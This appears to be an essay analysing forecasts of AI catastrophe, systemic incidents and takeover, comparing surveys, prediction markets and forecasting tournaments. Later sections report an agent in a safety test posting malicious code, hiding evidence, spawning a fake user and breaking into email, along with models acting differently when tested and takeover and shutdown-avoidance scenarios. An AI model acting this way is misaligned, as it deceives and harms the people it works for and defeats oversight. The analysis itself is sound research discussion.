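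The choice of respondents matters more when the event is very rare. Estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 1%. This gap may not be due only to who was asked, because the lower estimate predates the release of ChatGPT and the higher one assumes rapid progress.

A later deadline can raise an estimate more than a higher threshold lowers it. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of prediction markets, gives a price of 44% for a disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070, which was higher than the price for one costing $100 billion or killing a million people by 2030. The summit's 25% is also hard to convert to a shorter period. At a constant rate it would come to about 2% over five years, but few attendees can have expected the risk to be the same in every decade, since the median attendee thought it as likely as not that AI would be able to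 do over 90% of today's jobs by 2033.

### From 2050 to the next five years

LEAP's 62% needs the most conversion. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031, and multiplying the two figures gives 15.5%. The survey closed in June 2026, so "by 2031" covers about four and a half years if it means the start of that year and five and a half if it means the end. Scaling to exactly five years gives 17% in the first case and 14% in the second, so the answers support an estimate of about 15% but nothing more precise.

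An invented example shows how far the product of two medians can be from the median of the experts' overall figures. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 90%, 62% and 20%. If they put the chance that it happens by 2031, given that it happens by 2050, at 50%, 10% and 25% respectively, their overall figures for 2031 are 45%, 6% and 5%, with a median of 6%. If they instead answer 25%, 40% and 10%, the overall figures are 22.5%, 25% and 2%, with a median of 22.5%. Multiplying the medians gives 15.5% in both cases. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

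The form of the timing question may also have affected the result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents how likely an event was by a given year, and others by what year it would reach a given probability. Both forms should produce the same curve, but the answers differed, and the paper reports no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. LEAP's published answers give years for round probabilities such as 25% and 50%, which suggests that it used the second form, so a direct question about 2031 might have produced a figure other than 15%.

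### Deaths or dollars

In most of the questions about smaller events, an incident qualifies if it causes enough deaths or large enough financial losses. Dividing the loss threshold by the death threshold gives the loss counted as equivalent to one death.

| Question | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Automated AI Risk Outlook | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
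| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

These rates differ by a factor of 20,000. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million per life saved when weighing the costs of safety rules. Manifold's rules explicitly set a rate of $10 million per death, but most of the other rates probably result from choosing round numbers for both deaths and dollars.

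The rate matters because when a question joins two conditions with "or", the answer depends mostly on the one that is easier to meet. If a million deaths had a 1% chance and a $100 billion loss had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be between 20% and 21%. Doubling the chance of a million deaths would add at most one percentage point.

In the Delphi study, the threshold is almost certainly easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. The NotPetya attack caused more than $10 billion of damage without a comparable death toll, and the study also counts losses that build up over time. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, under rapid AI progress, yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI alone would be $93 billion or more by 2031. A million deaths would take something like a war or a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues accept that the experts may have focused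 on one kind of harm, perhaps because money was easy to quantify, and may have imagined different routes to the threshold.

Intangible harm is a third way to qualify. The top level of the study's scale includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and experts probably had something closer to that in mind when they gave power centralisation 18%. The Delphi figures may therefore mainly reflect financial losses for some risks and intangible harm for others, with deaths contributing little to either.

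The death threshold in LEAP's question is easier to reach than the cost threshold. One airliner crash could kill 50 people, whereas a $100 billion event would cost about ten times as much as NotPetya. The 62% forecast is therefore probably mainly about deaths. This makes it less informative about systemic incidents than the thresholds suggest, because 50 people can die in one building, whereas a single event costing $100 billion would almost have to affect many organisations. Even the events forecasters mentioned most often, errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, need not be systemic, since an attack on one hospital could meet the death threshold without spreading further.

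The Delphi study and LEAP both use $100 billion, so their answers can be checked against each other. Any single event that reached the Delphi threshold through deaths or money would also meet LEAP's, which asks for the same loss or far fewer deaths. LEAP's five-year figure should therefore be the higher of the two. Instead it is about 15%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Several differences could account for this:

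- the Delphi study counts intangible and cumulative harm;
- it assumes that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI;
- it reports a mean, while LEAP reports a median;
- its experts were rating risks in their own fields.

The third difference, whether a median or a mean is reported, could explain the gap by itself. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

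Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for a global catastrophe by 2030. They point out that their own threshold is lower, at 1 million deaths instead of about 800 million. If death tolls follow a power law, that difference could explain the whole gap. Going from 21.5% to 0.35% would require an exponent of about 0.6, and going to 0.01% about 1.2. Neither exponent is unusual, so the two sets of forecasters could hold much the same view of AI. But this calculation treats the 21.5% as a forecast of deaths. If it mainly reflects financial losses, the tournament figures are not evidence for or against it.

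Questions also differ in how quickly the harm must happen. A market with very few traders, *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, treats 1,000 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion and requires the harm to occur within three days. A fraud campaign that took $100 billion over a year could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, but this market would count only the worst three days. The shorter window is better for identifying a sudden cascade, but it would miss much of the damage from a shared model that made bad decisions for months before anyone noticed.

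### The effect of wording and answer format

The largest known effect of answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey on human extinction, in which the same sample of the public answered 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds of "1 in X". The "1 in X" version included ten examples, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

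The institute had changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Examples of rare events may have drawn people towards tiny probabilities. An empty percentage box may have led to higher answers, because many people type whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people tend to see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express a given amount of worry might therefore choose a higher number when answering in percentages. That fits the direction of the result but could hardly explain a 750,000-fold difference.

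An effect even a thousandth as large would be larger than every other difference between the catastrophe forecasts in the table. The effect matters much less for LEAP's 62%, which is far from zero. People who forecast regularly may also handle small probabilities better than the public does. Still, organisers who want to publish a figure such as 0.08% should ask for it in both formats and report both answers.

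Respondents can also answer different questions without realising it. LEAP's 2025 question about "rapid progress", whose answers the institute first reported as probabilities, is an example. The blogger titotal identified three separate questions that had become confused:

- how likely rapid progress is;
- how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice;
- what share of the panel will choose it, which is what LEAP asked.

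Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer about the panel's share is 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Neither figure matches the 23% chance the expert gives rapid progress. One superforecaster has admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks others probably did too, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

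The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It wanted to reward accuracy, and anyone can count the panel's choices even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for the probability directly, then adding a question that could be scored. That design is better because, as the question stood, an expert who doubted rapid progress and one who doubted the panel could give the same answer.

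Earlier surveys of AI researchers show similar effects. In 2022, one group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, even though this is a special case of the first event. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the difference might be only because different people answered and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People prefer round numbers, so a few extra answers on one side can double the median.

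The 2023 survey supports that explanation. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That difference is moderate, but because it crosses 50%, it moves the median from 5% to 10%. The survey also found another effect that is too large to explain in this way. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for full automation of every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

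### Who answers

The summit attendees' figure was 25%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the summit question covered disempowerment from any cause and the researchers' question covered only disempowerment caused by AI. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more.

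Who was asked probably matters more. Someone who thinks the danger is small or distant is unlikely to spend a career on it, and so is unlikely to be invited. One critic wrote that the organisers had heavily selected attendees for a particular outlook, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. The 59 also include only people who agreed to have their answers published. Their median describes the views of a group of influential people, but it can't represent expert opinion in general.

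The 2023 survey reached a much broader group but had its own selection problem. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778, or roughly 14%, took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "existential-risk perspective". If many others who doubted the risk also declined, the median of 5% is too high.

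Two more recent surveys can both be right, although their results seem to conflict. A team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) concludes that they are not. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance, worry more about surveillance or job losses, and want to slow development because of all three. Neither headline provides a probability that could go in the table.

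Surveys of other professions can be just as hard to convert. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, covers its survey of US national security leaders. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate while continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The 61% is a share of people who each chose their own level, so someone who estimated 2% and would tolerate 1% counts the same as someone who estimated 40% and would tolerate 30%.

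According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were not a cross-section of officials. The survey opened on 30 April 2026 and closed before the summer's disclosures of AI models breaking into real systems. The report's lead author expects that those incidents would have changed the results.

### Separating selection from expertise

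Specialists may give high estimates because they know more, or because people who were already worried became specialists. Both explanations predict that specialists will be more worried than other people, so comparing the two groups can't distinguish between them. Comparing more and less knowledgeable people within the same group is more useful.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin then put counterarguments and common questions to him. The survey matched the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. It adapted the question from the 2023 researcher survey by telling people to assume that AI companies would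 proceed largely unimpeded, and by offering seven ranges instead of letting them give any number.

Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. People who knew the arguments well did not give significantly different answers from people who barely knew them, so greater knowledge doesn't explain why this audience was so worried. Who chose to attend such a talk probably explains much of the difference. The "unimpeded" assumption and AI's considerable progress since 2023 may explain some of the rest.

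After the event the median moved to the 60–80% range. This apparent jump of 20 percentage points is partly a result of the wide ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers. How people changed their answers varied with prior knowledge. Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised theirs and two lowered them.

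This is useful evidence, but it comes from a small group who rated their own knowledge. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. The researchers' 5% is not a neutral baseline either. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose to build AI may be more confident that its problems can be solved, which could skew their answers in the opposite direction.

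LEAP put its harm question to three groups in the same words. Superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. If experts' concern came mainly from self-selection, superforecasters should have given a lower figure than experts, because organisers chose them for accuracy on other subjects. The public's lower figure suggests that forecasting skill or knowledge of AI raises estimates of moderately large harms, perhaps because it makes people more aware of how many AI systems could cause 50 deaths by 2050.

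The pattern was different for extreme harms. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Selection could explain more of that gap, because an interest in catastrophe was one reason for experts to take part. But the experts may also have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, and the medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

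Putting the question to AI models removes selection by willingness to take part. Kauk obtained valid answers to 97% of the queries in the study of language models. The models' median estimate was 10%, twice that of the researchers who answered the same question. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from US developers. Selection may still affect the estimates through the training data, because people who fear extinction from AI probably write about it more than people who rarely think about it.

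A better test would start with a random sample of people who had not chosen the subject. Organisers could pick half of them at random to take a course on AI and its risks, designed jointly by critics and worried specialists, and then compare the two halves' forecasts. Because the halves were picked at random, any difference would come from what people had learned.

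## Disagreements about AI and society that remain when the question is the same

Superforecasters and experts roughly agree about medium-sized incidents. Their answers to LEAP's harm question were 70% and 62%, respectively. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also reports few differences between the two groups on the panel's early questions, though experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. But superforecasters and experts have disagreed by large factors about the most extreme outcomes, even when they answered the same question.

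The clearest example is the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Teams of forecasters debated for several months, with prizes for good written reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers scored long-range answers by how well each person predicted the other forecasters' answers. The table shows median forecasts from Hadshar, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

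| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Global catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

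The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest for the worst event and the nearest date, but people are unreliable at expressing probabilities as small as one in a million. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. That is weak evidence for the lower figures, because the superforecasters' advantage at predicting answers came from predicting one another's, and many of them already knew each other's views.

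### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

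Concerned and sceptical participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion explains only part of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave as their reason that officials and ordinary people had started to pay more attention to the danger since GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

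The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They looked for ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The median pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be about 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, a reduction of only about 5%.

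The effect is small partly because people's estimates already allow for what they expect to learn. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 60% chance that testers will find the dangerous ability, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 26% if they do and 11% if they don't, for an overall estimate of 20%. A sceptic gives the finding a 20% chance and puts the risk at 3% with it and 0.5% without it, for an overall estimate of 1%. The two are 19 points apart now, and would be 23 points apart if testers found the ability and 10.5 if they didn't. If the chance of the finding is 40%, halfway between their forecasts, the average gap is 15.5 points. If both had given the finding the same chance and kept their overall estimates, the average gap would have stayed at 19.

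New developments can be expected to bring two people's forecasts closer only if the two disagree about what those developments will be. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments, so those developments could do little to settle their disagreement about 2100.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term effects on the economy, which get much more public attention, were a weak crux for both. Each group would learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that trusted peers would have learned something surprising, rather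 than that people follow their friends.

The groups' long-run forecasts were closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic chose 2450. Several sceptics also objected to being seen as relaxed about AI, with one writing that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

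### What the collaboration implies for the next five years

A forecaster can't simply scale the 20% down to five years, because the concerned group did not expect a constant hazard rate. The organisers also chose participants because their views differed, so the figures describe two camps in 2023 rather than the spread of expert opinion.

The participants' main disputes that apply to the next five years were about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how far to trust theoretical arguments. Some others, such as whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, hardly matter for a systemic incident. The collaboration gives little reason to expect that more discussion alone will make five-year forecasts converge.

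### Three positions in late 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent the method of training AI models on human ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A few days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

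Christiano puts the risk of AI takeover well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. If nearly all of this risk comes from superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving that soon, his estimate implies at least a 30% chance of takeover if it does (10% divided by one third).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September post that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the post while mocking the habit of making up such numbers. According to a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger considers current models low-risk and worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. He also said that Anthropic had not yet found a way to align superintelligence.

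Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, centred on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

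Kapoor and colleagues give no probability, but they make resilience central, which they would have little reason to do if they expected no incidents. Christiano and Hubinger give probabilities for takeover and extinction, neither of which is a systemic incident in the sense used here. A takeover might leave most people alive, so Christiano's 10% is not directly comparable with the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute quotes as experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

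### How fast capabilities will grow

Christiano's case for very rapid progress starts with the automation of AI research. If AI systems do more of the research, the amount and quality of research labour can grow much faster than they could through hiring. Better AI then does still more of the work. As evidence that this is close, he points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. He could also cite Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

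Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but doubt the usual ways of measuring it. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify. The group accepts that AI has improved rapidly on these tasks but sees a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In the group's first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

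The mathematical results do not settle this, because a computer can check a proof, and the answer depends on how much of AI research can be checked as easily. A researcher can quickly see whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a test score, but may need months to learn whether a new line of research was worthwhile. If most progress comes from changes that are easy to check, AI could speed up its own development long before it can write a good paper. The rejected papers are a better guide than the proofs if progress depends on choosing the right problems. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and good papers from those models would remove some of their best evidence.

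Most forecasters expect a slower pace than Christiano does. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it exists.

### How quickly capability becomes power to do harm

Even very capable AI has to act on the world before it can cause a disaster. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the obstacles to AI's benefits with medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Similar delays can limit harm. For example, a hospital that does not yet let AI prescribe drugs cannot have a mass prescribing error caused by AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that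 adoption lags well behind invention, partly for safety reasons.

Christiano's takeover scenario does not depend on hospitals or anyone else adopting AI. In Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), a group of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and eventually overthrow the US government. Patel adds that Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

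Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration doubted that cognitive ability would be enough. Some thought AI would also need strong physical capabilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and humanity would defend itself. These are good reasons to doubt extinction within five years. They are weaker reasons to doubt a takeover, and very weak reasons to doubt an attack on software that companies already share.

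The bottleneck argument is a good reason to expect systemic accidents from widely used models to increase gradually, but a weak reason to expect the same of attacks. A faulty payment model can stop only the banks that have adopted it, so slow adoption keeps the risk down. An AI-assisted attack can harm victims who have not adopted AI, just as NotPetya disabled the computers of companies using ordinary software. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want defences that do not depend on controlling the models.

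### Whether early incidents will bring protection in time

People often respond to warnings. The concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 did so partly because the response was stronger than they had expected. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would stop training its AI models on the live internet because of "significant risks" (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Some tournament forecasters thought organisations would keep AI away from critical systems for similar reasons, while others thought AI would be too efficient to resist.

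Christiano mainly doubts that there is enough time. He thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. According to Constantin, he also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems. He expects the security fixes to take months, possibly six to 12. Until then, if a company slows down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and keep going, which makes it harder to stop when stopping matters most. For that reason, Christiano wants developers to pause improvements to their training algorithms now.

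Governments might also hesitate. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano described an AI system that resists control by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against one another. The public might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or company was abusing its power.

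The disagreement is largely about whether safeguards can keep up with the growing use of AI. Suppose AI-caused shared failures start at a rate of 2% a year and the use of AI in critical work doubles annually. If safeguards halve the number of failures per use each year, the rate stays at 2% and the five-year probability is 9.5%. If they cut failures per use by a third each year, the rate grows by a third annually and the five-year probability is about 18%.

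Protective action is more likely to work against ordinary systemic incidents than against a takeover. Outages and attacks are usually visible, vary in size and leave someone able to repair the damage, so organisations can use each one to prepare for the next. This preparation helps much less if the first serious event is irreversible, or if the dangerous systems arrive within the six to 12 months that Christiano thinks the repairs will take.

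### Whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own

Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both argue that current training does not ensure that AI systems share people's goals. Training rewards answers that score well, which may differ from answers that help. Christiano gives the example of a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. Field reports that when people got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano also warns that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good test results are less reassuring than they look.

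In the GitHub case, the agent used deception to carry out a task it had been given. A lasting aim of its own, such as staying in operation or gaining power, would be a much stronger sign of takeover risk. Some tournament forecasters argued that AI systems would have no ill intent and would help researchers with safety. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

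The concerned side replies that an AI system doesn't need ill intent to be dangerous. Under a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, a system with almost any goal would have some reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help it reach the goal. The GitHub agent fits part of this hypothesis, since it treated people as obstacles to a task that had nothing to do with harming them. That is some of the real-world evidence the sceptics asked for in 2023, although it falls well short of an AI system that seeks power across many tasks.

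A forecaster of systemic incidents can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because an agent that attacks shared software to complete an assigned task could do as much damage as one with plans of its own. The incidents of 2026 are therefore better evidence about reckless behaviour, which could cause a systemic incident within five years, than about whether AI will eventually want to take over.

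### How much evidence an unprecedented claim needs

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the example of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of many large mammals, and was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether that willingness was a weakness. One suggested that it came from the position itself, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another agreed but thought this didn't solve the problem, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. In this reader's view, if such an argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record,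 that counts heavily against it. The same reader thought the concerned side had more reason for bias, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

An estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which Hadshar lists for comparison, is a good example of an argument with several steps. It covers the period to 2070 and concerns AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically:

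- building them becomes possible and affordable (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
- it is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of them seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).

Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives about 14%. A sceptic who halved all four would get 0.8%. Persuading the sceptic to accept one of Carlsmith's figures would raise that to only 1.7%, closing about 7% of the gap. This may be another reason the collaboration found no question that brought the groups together. If people disagree moderately about each of several steps, no single step explains most of the difference. Persuading Carlsmith to halve one figure would close about half the gap in percentage points, so the effect of a crux also depends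 on who changes their mind.

People can also disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires a long chain of events. The concerned participants summarized their case by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If five things each have a 70% chance of happening, the probability of catastrophe is 17% if catastrophe requires all five and 83% if survival does. We cannot tell from the past which description is right for superintelligence, and both sides in the collaboration agreed that base rates are harder to use for events without precedent.

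Shared systems have failed before, but forecasters who give a high probability of a systemic incident within five years usually also assume that the risk will grow at an unprecedented speed, and that assumption needs the most evidence.

### Two forecasters who differ only about speed

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on everything except the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, which Ana puts at 5% and Ben at 60%. The table shows their five-year probabilities for four events. The inputs for the accident are invented. The inputs for the systemic incident come from the outage example, with a yearly rate that starts at 2% and either stays constant or doubles every year. The global catastrophe figures are LEAP's medians for its slow and rapid scenarios, and the 30% for takeover is the minimum that Christiano's figures seemed to imply.

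| Event | Without rapid progress | With rapid progress | Ana | Ben | Ben's figure divided by Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accident with 50 deaths | 15% | 25% | 15.5% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Systemic incident | 9.5% | 46% | 11% | 32% | 2.8 |
| Global catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 5 |
| AI takeover | 0.1% | 30% | 1.6% | 18% | 11 |

Ana's figure for the systemic incident, for example, is (0.05 × 46%) + (0.95 × 9.5%), or about 11%.

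Ana and Ben nearly agree about the accident because it could easily happen without rapid progress. Their takeover estimates differ by a factor of 11 because, in this example, takeover hardly ever happens without rapid progress. The factor can't exceed 12, because the probability Ben gives to rapid progress is 12 times Ana's. A single disagreement about the speed of progress can produce the pattern seen among real forecasters, who give similar answers on medium-sized incidents and very different ones on the worst outcomes.

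Unlike Ana and Ben, real forecasters would probably still disagree about what to expect if rapid progress arrived. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world just as much. On that assumption, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. For extinction by 2200, the conditional medians were 3% and 7%, so much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon after AI's arrival the harm would come.

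## Whether the forecasts can be tested, and whether one number should be given

Ana gave an 11% chance of a systemic incident within five years, and Ben gave 32%. If no incident happens, a neutral observer should favour Ana by only about 1.3 to 1, because she gave that outcome 89% and Ben gave it 68%. If one does happen, the observer should favour Ben by about 2.9 to 1. Neither result would be strong evidence for either forecaster, and the five-year period will produce only one result.

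### Calibration and scoring rules

Researchers who measure forecasting skill combine results from many questions. Even then, checking calibration reveals only fairly large errors. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, usually between 5 and 16 of them will happen.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. A proper scoring rule also rewards forecasters for moving towards 0% or 100% when they have good reason to. One such rule, the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the difference between two forecasters' totals shows how many times more probability one gave to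 the whole set of outcomes than the other did.

Group forecasts do well on ordinary questions. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved prediction-market contracts and found the prices highly calibrated. But according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the same research found systematic over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. A bias in a few hundred questions about disasters would barely affect an average over a million contracts.

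Even on ordinary questions, scores may not show which of two similarly skilled forecasters is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### Why rare-event forecasts are hard to tell apart

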